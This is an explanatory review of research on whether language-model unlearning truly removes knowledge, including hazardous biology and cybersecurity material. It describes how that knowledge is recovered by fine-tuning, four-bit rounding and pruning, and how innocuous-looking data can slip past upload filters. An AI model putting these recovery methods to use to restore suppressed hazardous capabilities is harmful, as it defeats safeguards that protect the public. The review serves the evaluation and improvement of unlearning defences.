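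Some targets can't be split into independent sets T and V. Deeb and Roger give coding as an example, because programming exercises in T would teach the skill that the exercises in V are meant to measure. In *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, Roger suggests that many skills depend on knowledge that could be removed like any other, such as the syntax of Python. That may be right, but the test still wouldn't work for coding, because almost every Python program uses the same syntax.

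The same difficulty arises when testing whether a behaviour has been removed. Sondej and colleagues also tried to remove two tendencies from models, flattering users and giving abusive replies about animals, then fine-tuned the models on some examples and tested them on others. Training on abusive replies can make almost any model more abusive, so an increase in abuse on the held-out examples doesn't show that the tendency had survived in the weights.

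### Newer methods

In 2025 and 2026, several teams ran the same test on new methods. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) made the widest comparison, in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 80% of the facts and tested it on the other 20%. Each cell below gives accuracy after unlearning and then after fine-tuning on T. Accuracy here is the average probability the model gives to the right option, so guessing still scores 25%.

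| Method | Cybersecurity | Biology | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no fine-tuning | 57.6 | 64.0 | 68.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 25.1 → 57.0 | 29.0 → 69.0 | 46.1 → 64.0 |
| NPO | 23.9 → 57.1 | 25.9 → 66.7 | 27.9 → 63.4 |
| RMU | 28.7 → 54.6 | 26.7 → 49.8 | 33.0 → 64.3 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 → 55.8 | 29.9 → 58.8 | 27.0 → 51.5 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2 → 37.2 | 22.1 → 29.7 | 32.7 → 39.4 |
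| MLP Breaking + CIR + SAM | 26.2 → 28.5 | 25.9 → 31.4 | 26.6 → 36.9 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9 → 31.6 | 22.8 → 26.4 | 25.9 → 30.9 |

MLP Breaking trains some of the network's layers so that their outputs on forget-set text differ from the original ones. Of the additions to this method, CIR removes from each weight update whatever is common to many texts, SAM (sharpness-aware minimisation) steers training towards weights whose effect survives small changes, and MCU applies the unlearning to the less prominent directions in the model's internal activity.

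The older methods fail here much as they did in Deeb and Roger's tests. Fine-tuning after gradient ascent raised the biology score above the original model's, so it must have done more than undo the unlearning. Xiao and colleagues don't report the original model's score after the same fine-tuning, so we can't calculate recovery rates from these figures.

The combinations in the last rows do far better, with little loss of general ability. With MCU, the score on the full MMLU exam stayed between 63.8% and 64.7%, against 65.1% originally, whereas RMU lowered it to between 45.5% and 56.8% and the knowledge still came back. MCU also gave good results on Gemma2-9B and Qwen3-8B, although Qwen3-8B still reached 36.4% on cybersecurity. The ranking among the best rows is uncertain because a fifth of the filtered questions is only about 29 in biology and 41 in cybersecurity, too few for a difference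 of three or four points to mean much.

Sondej and Yang, who introduced CIR and MLP Breaking, link recovery to the damage done during unlearning. In 50 runs, they recorded accuracy on the forgotten facts when the loss on retained text had risen by 0.1%, then continued unlearning. Fine-tuning afterwards never raised accuracy above that recorded level. On this account, only unlearning that does almost no damage lasts, and the 5% that Deeb and Roger allowed was far too much, though their limit was on accuracy rather than loss, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable. Sondej and Yang found the 0.1% threshold by trial and error. Under that limit, none of the older methods they tried lowered accuracy on the forgotten facts by more than one point.

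Guo and colleagues put partly unlearned blocks of layers back into the original model, freeze everything else and unlearn again, so that unlearning can't hide the knowledge by changing other layers. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, fine-tuning on T then raised accuracy from 25.9% to 36.0% on Years and from 29.2% to 38.8% on WMDP-Deduped. With gradient difference alone, accuracy on Years rose from 25.9% to 68.3%. The results depended heavily on the number and size of the blocks, with accuracy on Years after fine-tuning ranging from 15.2% to 50.0%.

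Their results also show why a low score after fine-tuning should be read alongside a check of the model's general abilities. NPO ended at only 38.8% on the MMLU questions, but the unlearned model had scored zero on separate tests of reasoning and factual knowledge. It was probably too damaged to answer much of anything, so the low score is weak evidence of robust removal.

Most of these tests use multiple choice. Sondej and colleagues instead measured the probability the model gives each token of the correct answer. They fine-tuned the model on 94 biology facts, each in three phrasings, and tested it on 95 others. With their method, RepSelect, the average probability on Llama-3.1-8B was 0.017 after unlearning and only 0.033 after fine-tuning. Across three models and five datasets, the drop that remained after fine-tuning was 4 to 40 times as large as with the best older method.

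Those multiples somewhat overstate RepSelect's advantage. Sondej and colleagues stopped every method at the same very low level of disruption, when NPO and RMU had barely begun to unlearn the biology, so these two methods had produced little forgetting to test. They also tuned each method for the lowest score after this same fine-tuning attack. And a model that no longer produces an answer may still recognise it. Sondej and Yang had found that losses acting on the model's output stopped it from recalling answers but not from picking them out of a list.

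A looser version of the test trains on general text about a topic and leaves out the answers to the test questions. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that after such training, accuracy on Gemma was 51.5% with its method and 85.4% with the next most effective one. On Llama, accuracy with its method was 65.4%. In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) erased 18 topics, including Harry Potter and the Second World War, by editing token embeddings as well as later layers. Accuracy on Llama after retraining was 35%, against 70% to 76% for earlier methods. Some of the recovered accuracy in these tests could be new learning. Training on one person's birthday doesn't help a model guess another's, but a paragraph about Hogwarts may help it guess something else about the books even if the paragraph doesn't contain the answer.

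## Fine-tuning on a few forgotten examples, retained data or unrelated text

Deeb and Roger's test needs hundreds of facts that can't be inferred from one another. A tester without such a list can fine-tune on other data, such as a few passages from the forget set, data the model was meant to keep, or general web pages. The more this data could teach the model about the forgotten material, the weaker the evidence that any recovered knowledge was still in the weights.

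A model that can describe a scene from Harry Potter after fine-tuning on the novels may have learned the scene again, but if it can do so after fine-tuning on recipes, the scene was almost certainly still in the weights. The less a model could have learned about the scene from the fine-tuning data, the stronger the evidence that the knowledge was already there. If the model still can't describe the scene after training on recipes, that is only weak evidence that the scene was removed, because recipes may be a poor way of undoing the unlearning.

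### A few examples from the forget set

Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, tested a model called Who's Harry Potter. Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich had made it in 2023 by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on text that replaced details of the Harry Potter world with generic ones. The model's "familiarity", GPT-4's grade for how well it completes passages about that world, fell by 77%.

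Lynch and colleagues fine-tuned both the unlearned and the original model on excerpts from the first three novels. They used 800 sentences in one run and 8,000 in another, about 1% and 10% of the series. With 8,000 sentences, the unlearned model came close to the familiarity the original had before any fine-tuning. The original model still did better after the same fine-tuning.

This isn't strong evidence that the knowledge had survived, because the excerpts contain the answers to some of the test prompts. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a prompt about who Harry's friends are. The Familiarity score also rises when a model uses Harry Potter terms, which any model would pick up from the novels. Lynch and colleagues had better evidence from a test without fine-tuning, in which the unlearned model answered Harry Potter trivia about as well as the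 original.

Hu and colleagues kept the test answers out of the fine-tuning data. They used gradient ascent to make Phi-1.5, a small language model, forget ten of TOFU's invented authors. They then chose one book by each author and fine-tuned the model only on questions and answers that didn't mention it. In one test, the model had to continue a list of famous books by the invented author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti that already included *Promise by the Seine*. The original model gave *Le Petit Sultan*, and the unlearned model gave "Tensor Law". After fine-tuning on questions that mentioned only *Promise by the Seine*, the model gave *Le Petit Sultan* again. It was very unlikely to produce that title by chance, so the weights must still have contained it.

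They also fine-tuned an unlearned Llama-2 on Harry Potter text that contained neither "Hermione" nor "Granger", and the model recovered her name. This shows that the name was in the weights, but not that the model had learned it from the forget set, since Llama-2 had surely seen it in pretraining too.

In both experiments, the missing words came back in more than 70% of cases when the unlearning had been light, and less often when it had gone further. More fine-tuning didn't always help; on TOFU, the success rate fell after 40 steps.

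For WMDP, Hu and colleagues used fine-tuning text that was further from the forget set. They picked 15 questions, found public articles on the same subjects and had GPT write paragraphs of general background that didn't directly answer any test question. In one example, GPT-4's grade for an answer by Zephyr-7B fell from 8 to 1 after unlearning and returned to 8 after fine-tuning on two public articles. But the grade measures how relevant the answer is to the question, and articles on the subject could teach a model to sound relevant, so this result is less convincing than the one with the invented book title.

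### Retained data alone

A model has already trained on its retained data, so training on it again should teach the model very little about the forget set. Siddiqui and colleagues ran the cleanest experiment of this kind, using image classifiers.

Siddiqui and colleagues trained their main model, a ResNet-18 with about 11 million weights, for 300 passes over CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small pictures in ten classes. The forget set was 500 pictures of aeroplanes, a tenth of that class, chosen as the least typical according to published scores. They applied ten existing unlearning methods and then fine-tuned each unlearned model for ten passes, using only the retained pictures.

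The retrained reference still recognised only about half of the forgotten aeroplanes after this fine-tuning, while several unlearned models rose from about 50% to nearly 100%. Three methods did especially badly:

- SCRUB, which pushes the model's predictions on the forget set away from the original ones
- random relabelling, which trains the model on random labels for the forget set
- circuit breakers, which change the model's internal representations of the forget set

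Before the fine-tuning, these models were about as accurate as the reference on the forgotten pictures, so anyone comparing only those scores would have thought the unlearning had worked.

Some methods resisted recovery better, including two that shrink the weights while training on the retained data. Siddiqui and colleagues link this resistance to how far the weights had moved from the original model's. The most resistant methods also had the lowest accuracy on ordinary test images.

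The reference model had trained on every retained picture and still got half of the forgotten ones wrong, so the retained pictures can't explain a recovered accuracy near 100%. The difference must come from the original model's training on the forget set, which the unlearning did not undo.

When the experimenters added 100 of the forgotten aeroplanes to the fine-tuning data, the reference improved slightly on the rest. Training on some unusual aeroplanes helps a model recognise others, so without a reference, a tester could mistake that learning for recovery. A forget set of 500 unusual pictures from all ten classes avoided this problem. The reference's accuracy stayed very low no matter how many of them were in the fine-tuning data, while many of the unlearned models again reached nearly 100%.

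Recovery also depended partly on the model having seen the retained pictures before. When Siddiqui and colleagues replaced them with test pictures that were new to the model, recovery was weaker for SCRUB. A tester who has the real retain set should therefore use it rather than a substitute from the same source.

The size of the effect may not carry over to language models. The classifier had trained on its data hundreds of times, while a language model sees much of its pretraining text only a few times. The classifier was also fine-tuned on all of its training data except the forget set, and nobody testing a large language model could fine-tune it on all of its pretraining text. Finally, the classifier had to forget particular pictures, whereas a language model may have learned a fact from thousands of documents. At least one method, TAR, did give different results in the two kinds of model.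 It made Che and colleagues' language models more resistant to fine-tuning, though much less fluent, but added no resistance in the classifier.

### Unrelated text

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) report in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that fine-tuning a language model on ten examples unrelated to the forget set can recover most of the hazardous capabilities that RMU had suppressed. Ten unrelated examples can't teach a model biology or cybersecurity, so this is strong evidence that RMU had left the knowledge in place.

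In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) fine-tuned on more data, taken from OpenWebText, a general collection of web pages. They tested RMU and LLMU, which in their version was gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on retained text. They applied each method to two models to make them forget either biology articles from Wikipedia or WMDP's forget set. Each cell below gives the accuracy of the original model, then its accuracy after unlearning and after 1,000 steps of fine-tuning on web pages. The first column of results shows accuracy on the biology and medical subjects in MMLU.

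| Model and method | Biology (Wikipedia) | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, LLMU | 64.6 → 7.4 → 64.7 | 66.3 → 18.5 → 66.2 | 42.0 → 14.3 → 41.8 |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 64.6 → 9.7 → 59.9 | 66.3 → 14.6 → 65.7 | 42.0 → 10.6 → 41.1 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, LLMU | 69.6 → 11.7 → 71.3 | 71.0 → 3.0 → 72.7 | 46.6 → 1.0 → 47.1 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, RMU | 69.6 → 13.6 → 69.5 | 71.0 → 10.8 → 72.0 | 46.6 → 6.0 → 46.8 |

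In most cases, 100 steps were enough for a full recovery. Doshi and Stickland didn't run the same fine-tuning on a model that had never learned the material, and OpenWebText probably includes some biology, so some of the recovery could be new learning. But a model is unlikely to learn so much so quickly from general web pages, and new learning is unlikely to bring nearly every score back to almost exactly its original value.

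The scores after unlearning are below the 25% expected from guessing because the models often gave no answer. Llama with LLMU got 3.0% of WMDP's biology questions right overall, but 59.4% of those it answered. In that case, fine-tuning may have done little more than get the model to answer again. With RMU, only 29.6% of Llama's answers were right, so fine-tuning must have done more than get it to answer again.

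Fine-tuning on harmless text doesn't always work this well. In *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, fine-tuning on Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles that also served as the retain set, left WMDP scores well below the original model's. The paper's defence, which adds random noise during unlearning, generally increased recovery. The experiments differ from Doshi and Stickland's in several ways, and neither paper tests which difference matters.

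### How much data each source needs

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, compared fine-tuning on forgotten, retained and unrelated data in the same model. They first used gradient ascent to remove computer code and abstracts of scientific papers from Yi-6B, an open model with six billion weights, in 100 successive requests. This reduced accuracy on the forget set from 78.9% to zero. They then fine-tuned the model on different amounts of each kind of data. The table below gives accuracy on the forget set afterwards, with the amount of data in the first column as a percentage of the forget set's size.

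| Amount of data | Forget set | Retained data | Unrelated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 30% | 75.8% | 11.2% | 6.5% |
| 60% | 77.1% | 45.2% | 38.8% |
| 100% | 79.2% | 75.9% | 65.7% |

A tester who had fine-tuned on only a small amount of retained or unrelated data would have wrongly concluded that no knowledge was left, because fine-tuning on ten times as much restored most of the accuracy.

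Xu and colleagues also tried to recover the forgotten material without fine-tuning. They stored each weight in four bits, reworded the prompts, added a jailbreak, and put five examples from the forget set in the prompt. None of these raised accuracy above 0.03%, whereas fine-tuning raised it to 78.2%.

The model had lost nearly all of its abilities, not only its knowledge of the forget set. Prompting can't get an answer from a model that can no longer write, so this result doesn't show that rounding and prompting are generally weak tests. At a slightly lower learning rate, the same unlearning procedure reduced accuracy on retained text from 65.5% to 6.2% and the score on school maths problems from 39.6% to zero.

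The same collapse makes the recovery from unrelated data hard to interpret. Accuracy here is presumably the share of next tokens the model predicts correctly, and any working model can predict many of the tokens in an abstract it has never seen. Fine-tuning on unrelated text may therefore have restored the model's general ability to predict text rather than its memory of these abstracts. Xu and colleagues had no retrained reference to show how much accuracy to expect from general ability alone.

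One method did resist fine-tuning on both retained and unrelated data. It combines gradient difference with WAGLE, which changes only the weights with the most influence on the forget set. Fine-tuning on retained data raised Yi-6B's accuracy on the forget set from 37.8% after unlearning to 46.9%. In a second run with stronger unlearning, fine-tuning on unrelated data raised accuracy only from 27.8% to 31.5%. Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B also recovered little accuracy after fine-tuning on unrelated data.

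Xu and colleagues call this forgetting "seemingly irreversible". The qualifier matters because these runs fine-tuned only on retained and unrelated data. In their main experiments, a tenth of the forget set restored performance, so the obvious next test would be to try the same with WAGLE. The unlearning also lowered Yi-6B's accuracy on retained text by 10 to 14 points.

### Similar sentences about other subjects

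In tests with BLUR, a benchmark that Hu published with other colleagues in 2025, fine-tuning on harmless text restored more knowledge the closer the text was to the forgotten topic. For Harry Potter, for instance, passages about the character restored more than passages about wizards and magic in general, which in turn restored more than "lorem ipsum", the meaningless Latin that designers use as filler.

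Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, argue that BLUR's comparison was unfair. BLUR trained for one pass over each dataset, which gave larger datasets more steps, and measured recovery only at the end, although the score could peak earlier. When Yoon and colleagues gave every dataset the same number of steps and used the best score reached during training, most of the advantage of related topics disappeared. For Harry Potter, lorem ipsum worked about as well as the other two.

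They then tested another explanation, that sentence structure matters more than topic. They made Llama-2-7B forget ten TOFU authors and tested whether it could still name them. The test questions typically began "What is the full name of the author" and then gave a place and date of birth. One fine-tuning set contained other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born or what they wrote. The other contained questions with the same wording as the test, but about authors the model was meant to remember.

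To measure the similarity of two sentences $s_1$ and $s_2$, they counted the smallest number of single-character changes $d$ that turns one into the other:

$$\text{Sim}(s_1,s_2)=1-\frac{d(s_1,s_2)}{\max(|s_1|,|s_2|)}$$

Identical sentences score 1. Average similarity to the test questions was 0.45 for the name questions about other authors and 0.23 for the other questions about the same authors. The table shows how many of the forgotten names came back in one set of runs. The last column is for a retrained reference model, which gave none of the names after fine-tuning on either dataset.

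| Fine-tuning steps | Same authors, other questions | Other authors, name questions | Retrained reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| 23 | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| 35 | 0% | 70% | 0% |
| 47 | 0% | 70% | 0% |

The reference's scores show that the model didn't learn the names from the fine-tuning data, so they must have been in the unlearned model's weights. The questions that restored the knowledge came from retained data, while those that failed to restore it came from the forget set itself. The data with the most information about the forgotten authors are therefore not always the best for recovering knowledge of them.

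Yoon and colleagues attribute this to the opening words that many TOFU answers share, such as "The full name of the author is". Gradient ascent made these words much less likely but had less effect on the names that follow them. When they supplied the opening, the unlearned model completed it with the right name about 90% of the time. Fine-tuning on similar questions makes the opening likely again, and the model then completes it with the name.

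The result is convincing for TOFU, but it's less clear that sentence structure is the whole explanation. There were only about ten names to recover, and the two datasets differ in more than wording. A question about where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born trains the model to go from his name to a place, while the test requires it to go from a place and date to a name.

Yoon and colleagues ran two further experiments on knowledge from pretraining. In the first, they made Llama-2-7B forget Harry Potter and tested it on ten trivia questions. Fine-tuning the model on passages about the characters had little effect, even though the passages contained full or partial answers to five of the questions. Fine-tuning it on questions worded like the test questions, but about Frodo, Sherlock Holmes and other fictional subjects, raised the scores again, sometimes to the original level or above.

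The second used a biochemistry article from WMDP's forget set and five questions about it. The forget set was ordinary prose, unlike the test questions. Fine-tuning on nonsense in the form of the questions had a weak effect. Fine-tuning on the article's own sentences, with key terms replaced by words such as "caravans" and "stalactites", restored almost everything after about 24 steps. This suggests that the fine-tuning data should resemble the text the model unlearned, whatever form the test takes. But the altered sentences still named the relevant enzymes, so this dataset was not free of the topic.

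Testers should include fine-tuning data that match the form of the forget set but cover other subjects. If the forget set consists of questions and answers, a test that uses only encyclopedia articles could miss much of the recoverable knowledge. Testers should fine-tune for the same number of steps on each dataset. If they have a retrained reference model, they should fine-tune it the same way to check that the data don't teach the answers.

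The same point applies to the remedy Yoon and colleagues propose. Before unlearning, they had GPT-4o reword the forget set's questions in many different ways. After 50 steps of unlearning, fine-tuning on the name questions about other authors no longer recovered any names. But the rewording had also reduced the similarity between the fine-tuning questions and the forget set from 0.45 to 0.22. A harder test would reword the fine-tuning questions in the same variety of ways.

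### Fine-tuning with no wish to recover anything

Suppose a company downloads a model that has unlearned biology and fine-tunes it to answer customers' questions, using data that contains no biology. Doshi and Stickland's results suggest that the model could still recover the forgotten knowledge, perhaps within 100 steps.

Some ordinary choices could make this more likely. People often mix retained data from earlier training into fine-tuning so that the model doesn't lose its other abilities. Customer questions and answers used for fine-tuning may have the same form as the forget set. Many companies also use LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, because it needs fewer computing resources. In Yoon and colleagues' experiments, LoRA brought the forgotten names back faster than fine-tuning all the weights. Recovery also depended on the unlearning method. Models trained to say "I don't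 know" recovered nearly all the names within a few steps, while those unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO recovered fewer.

A company that sells fine-tuning as a service can reject uploads about a forbidden topic, but as Yoon and colleagues point out, data that share only the sentence structure of the forgotten material look harmless. Rejecting such data would turn away many legitimate customers.

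It's hard to say how often this would happen in practice. Small amounts of unrelated data had no effect in Xu and colleagues' experiment, and Wikitext had only a partial effect on WMDP scores. None of these experiments used a typical company's data and settings.

It is sensible to test for the forgotten knowledge again after every round of fine-tuning, using questions that the new data don't answer. Recovery can peak partway through, so this testing should cover any saved version that might be used, not only the last one. If the knowledge has returned, a company that only downloaded the model may not have the forget set needed to remove it again. Before release, the original developer can fine-tune the model on the kinds of data its users are likely to have and publish how much of the knowledge returned.

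## Rounding the weights and other changes without training

In a fine-tuning test, the tester has to show that the new data didn't teach the model the answers. Rounding the weights, called *quantization*, avoids this problem because it needs no data. Many people who download a model also round its weights before running it on their own hardware, because a model with seven billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight but only 3.5 at four bits.

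If unlearned knowledge comes back after rounding, it must still have been in the weights, because rounding uses no other information. But if unlearning had left the model unable to answer anything, a higher score after rounding may only show that the model can answer again, since any working model gets some questions right by guessing.

### How small changes get lost

The simplest kind of rounding takes a block of weights and moves each one to the nearest multiple of a step size $\Delta$:

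$$Q(w)=\Delta\cdot\operatorname{Round}\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right),\qquad \Delta=\frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of bits and $\max|w|$ is the largest absolute value in the block. If that value is 0.5, $\Delta$ is 0.0625 at four bits and about 0.0039 at eight. Suppose unlearning changes one weight from 0.100 to 0.101. At four bits both values round to 0.125, so the change disappears.

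The change survives only if it moves the weight across the boundary between two rounding intervals. For a weight at a random position in its interval, the probability of this is the size of the change divided by $\Delta$. A change of 0.001 therefore has a 1.6% chance of surviving at four bits and a 26% chance at eight.

A change smaller than $\Delta$ can survive rounding, because a weight close to a boundary can cross it with a tiny change and then move by a whole step. Zhang and colleagues, in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, write that a change has to exceed $\Delta$ to survive, which isn't quite right. If each of the million weights in a block rises by 0.001, about 16,000 cross a boundary at four bits, and each of those rises by 0.0625. The total rise is about 1,000, the same as before rounding.

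Yuan and Yuan (2026) make this argument in general form in *BFloat16 Writeback Freezing Makes LLM Unlearning Fragile to Wide-Gap Four-Bit Quantization*. If the weights lie at random positions in their rounding intervals, the expected change after rounding equals the change before it. Rounding adds noise, but this largely averages out over many weights. So small updates alone don't explain why knowledge comes back.

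### The results on MUSE

In October 2024, Zhang and colleagues published the result that started this line of work. They applied six methods to the news articles and Harry Potter novels in MUSE: gradient ascent and NPO, each used alone or with one of the two usual retain terms (training on the retain set, or a penalty for changing predictions on it). The table gives each method's score for news, out of 100, at full precision, eight bits and four bits.

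| Model | Continuing forgotten articles | Questions on forgotten articles | Questions on retained articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.4 → 40.8 → 34.2 | 63.9 → 66.4 → 54.4 | 55.2 → 54.1 → 48.2 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 → 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 → 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent + retain training | 0.0 → 0.0 → 25.0 | 28.9 → 26.9 → 50.1 | 34.2 → 33.6 → 47.7 |
| Gradient ascent + penalty | 14.1 → 15.3 → 33.8 | 27.1 → 29.0 → 50.9 | 23.1 → 24.5 → 45.8 |
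| NPO | 0.0 → 0.0 → 16.2 | 0.0 → 0.0 → 25.4 | 0.0 → 0.0 → 27.9 |
| NPO + retain training | 0.3 → 0.1 → 33.2 | 46.1 → 44.2 → 51.4 | 38.6 → 37.0 → 48.2 |
| NPO + penalty | 16.6 → 17.0 → 34.1 | 36.6 → 37.2 → 53.7 | 33.3 → 29.5 → 48.8 |

Eight-bit rounding made little difference to the unlearned models. Four-bit rounding brought most of the knowledge back in every model whose unlearning method protected utility. On average, these models retained 21% of the knowledge at full precision and 83% at four bits. The percentages appear to be shares of the original model's score at the same precision, and they aren't adjusted for what a retrained reference model would score.

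Rounding lowers the original model's score on retained articles (last column), as expected from a loss of precision, but it raises the unlearned models' scores to nearly the level of the rounded original. After rounding, the unlearned models had gone back to behaving much like the rounded original in general, not only on the forgotten articles.

Zhang and colleagues also tried GPTQ and AWQ, two more careful kinds of rounding that use sample text to limit the damage. The results were within a few points of those from simple rounding. The sample text is usually general, such as Wikipedia articles, so the models are unlikely to have relearned the forgotten news from it.

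Gradient ascent on its own scored zero at every precision, but this isn't evidence that the knowledge was gone, because its utility was also zero and the damage was too great for rounding to undo. NPO on its own also scored zero on both measures at full precision, but at four bits some of the knowledge it was meant to remove and some of the knowledge it was meant to keep came back. The results for RMU on the novels were similar. Its score for questions about them rose from 0.0 to 29.3, and its score for material it was meant to keep rose from 0.0 to 41.8.

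All this knowledge came from fine-tuning. For knowledge from pretraining, Zhang and colleagues used RWKU, a benchmark about famous people, and found that rounding had smaller and less consistent effects. After unlearning with gradient ascent, four-bit rounding raised the score on fill-in-the-blank questions from 46.1 to 64.6, compared with 85.9 for the original model. After unlearning with NPO, rounding raised the score only from 46.2 to 48.9.

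### Weights that never moved

Mishra and Mehreen (2026), in *QUAIL*, measured how far the weights move during unlearning. They used gradient ascent with retain training on the MUSE news articles and found that, before any rounding, 83% of the weights were identical to those in the original model. When they rounded both models with a single step size for all the weights, 99.2% matched at eight bits and practically all matched at four.

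They attribute the recovered knowledge to the overlap at four bits. But the overlap at eight bits is also very high, and Zhang and colleagues found that unlearning survives eight-bit rounding. (The quantizers used in practice set a separate step for each small block of weights, so the overlap would be lower with them.) The few weights that do cross a boundary seem to carry enough of the change to preserve the unlearning, as the averaging argument predicts, so something other than high overlap must cause the recovery at four bits.

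Yuan and Yuan trace much of the problem to how the unlearning programs store weights during training. Many use bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only two or three significant digits. Near 0.01, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.00006 apart. At the usual learning rate of $10^{-5}$, each training step's update to a weight is about 0.00001. That is less than half the gap, so the program rounds the weight back to its old value each time. Only weights smaller than about 0.004 can move, because bfloat16 values are closer together at that size. In the program Zhang and colleagues used, 83% of the weights never moved.

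The averaging argument fails here because the weights that changed all lie near zero. Some four-bit formats have such a wide interval around zero that all of these weights round to zero, or very close to it, both before and after unlearning, so rounding can erase the whole change.

To test this, Yuan and Yuan repeated NPO with retain training on the news articles and changed only how the program rounded each new weight. With *stochastic rounding*, the program rounds up or down at random, with probabilities that make the average correct, so small steps add up. This let 92% of the weights change instead of 17%. After ten passes over the data, both models scored zero on continuing the forgotten articles. Rounding their weights to FP4, a four-bit format, then raised the score to 30.2 for the model trained with ordinary rounding, but only to 0.09 for the one trained with stochastic rounding.

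Unlearning had gone much further than necessary in both of those models, so Yuan and Yuan also compared versions in which they had stopped it much earlier. FP4 rounding raised the ordinary version's score from 9.1 to 34.0 and the stochastic version's from 10.8 to 12.8. Each figure is an average of three runs.

Stochastic rounding also made the total change to the weights larger, so frozen weights aren't the whole explanation. In a model with one billion weights, Yuan and Yuan separated the two effects by storing everything in 32 bits, which avoids freezing, and allowing only about 9% of the weights to change. FP4 rounding raised the probability of the forgotten answers by 26 points when these were the weights nearest zero, but didn't raise it when they were the same number of random or large weights. In the seven-billion-weight model, the same restriction reproduced only part of the FP4 recovery,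 with a score of 8.0 instead of about 30.

A tester can therefore get different results for the same unlearning method because of details unrelated to its loss. OpenUnlearning, the toolkit from Dorna and colleagues, stores weights in bfloat16 when it runs on one graphics card but keeps 32-bit copies when it runs on several, so the same method could pass the rounding test on one setup and fail it on the other. Comparing the weights before and after unlearning takes little time and shows whether most of them stayed the same.

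The result also depends on the four-bit format. The model that scored 30.2 after FP4 rounding scored only 1.4 after rounding to NF4, another four-bit format with differently spaced values. In a single run with GPTQ, using one step size for each row of weights raised the score by 10 points, while using one for each block of 128 weights raised it by 2. A tester who tries only one format could easily miss the recovery, so it's worth trying several and reporting the block size for each.

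Rounding can also damage a model. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) reports that NF4 rounding lowered text-based scores in many of its 150 unlearned models. A lower score on the forget set after rounding may come from this damage, so the tester should round the original model too, for comparison.

### Pruning

Pruning shrinks a model by setting its smallest weights to zero, and it needs no data either. If unlearning changed only weights near zero, pruning should undo it much as coarse rounding would.

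Yuan and Yuan tested this with Gemma-4-E4B, a 2026 model from Google, after NPO on TOFU. The unlearned model gave the answers it was meant to forget an average probability of 47.4%. Pruning the model by setting the smallest fifth of the weights in each layer to zero raised the probability to 60.1%, close to the original model's 62.1%. When unlearning used stochastic rounding, it lowered the probability to 6.2%, and pruning then changed it by only 0.3 points.

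The ordinary version had barely unlearned, so there was little to recover. The experiment with the one-billion-weight model gives clearer evidence. In a second set of runs, pruning raised the probability of the forgotten answers by 39 points when unlearning had changed only the weights nearest zero, and by less than one point when it had changed random or large weights.

### Methods meant to survive rounding

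Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy called SURE, which makes larger changes to a smaller part of the model. It raises the learning rate to $10^{-4}$, ten times the usual rate, and updates only the modules (such as a layer's attention heads or feed-forward network) where the forget loss has the largest gradient. In their experiments, SURE updated the top 1% to 10% of modules.

In *KUDA*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also change only part of the model. They find the layers whose feed-forward networks matter most for recalling facts, then train the model to move its representations of forget-set text away from their original values. They remove the parts of each update that would disturb the model's representations of retained text.

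The table shows both methods on the Harry Potter novels, with scores at full precision and then at four bits.

| Method | Continuing the novels | Questions on the novels | Questions on retained material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 99.8 → 85.3 | 59.4 → 36.8 | 66.9 → 50.5 |
| Gradient ascent + penalty | 23.8 → 75.6 | 25.1 → 34.6 | 51.9 → 51.3 |
| Gradient ascent + penalty, with SURE | 16.6 → 16.4 | 25.3 → 28.4 | 46.5 → 35.5 |
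| NPO + retain training | 3.2 → 66.0 | 27.4 → 31.9 | 57.0 → 53.2 |
| NPO + retain training, with SURE | 0.0 → 0.0 | 31.2 → 24.4 | 46.1 → 43.2 |
| KUDA | 0.1 → 1.6 | 26.7 → 16.7 | 62.0 → 48.0 |

SURE prevents the novels' text from coming back, but it lowers utility, in one case severely. With gradient ascent and retain training, the score on a truthfulness test fell from 35.1 to 0.2 and the trivia score from 6.7 to zero. On news, unlearning with SURE also removed less to begin with. NPO with retain training lowered the score for continuing the articles to 0.3, but with SURE the score fell only to 23.4. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend heavily on the settings.

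The higher learning rate may account for most of the benefit. In a single run, Yuan and Yuan raised NPO's learning rate to $10^{-4}$ without choosing modules, and the FP4 score for continuing the news articles fell to zero. Choosing modules can still protect utility. When Zhang and colleagues removed this step from gradient ascent with the penalty, the score on retained material fell from 46.5 to 1.6. With NPO and retain training, however, that score was higher without choosing modules.

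QUAIL, the method Mishra and Mehreen propose, takes a different approach. It adds a loss that pushes the model's output scores on forget-set examples away from the original model's:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{hinge}}=\operatorname{average}_k\;\max(0,\;0.5-d_k)$$

Here $d_k$ is how far the score for output $k$ has moved, measured before the model turns its scores into probabilities. The loss is zero once every score has moved by at least 0.5. Mishra and Mehreen argue that this requires weight changes large enough to survive rounding. I don't think that follows, because many tiny weight changes can add up to a large change in an output score.

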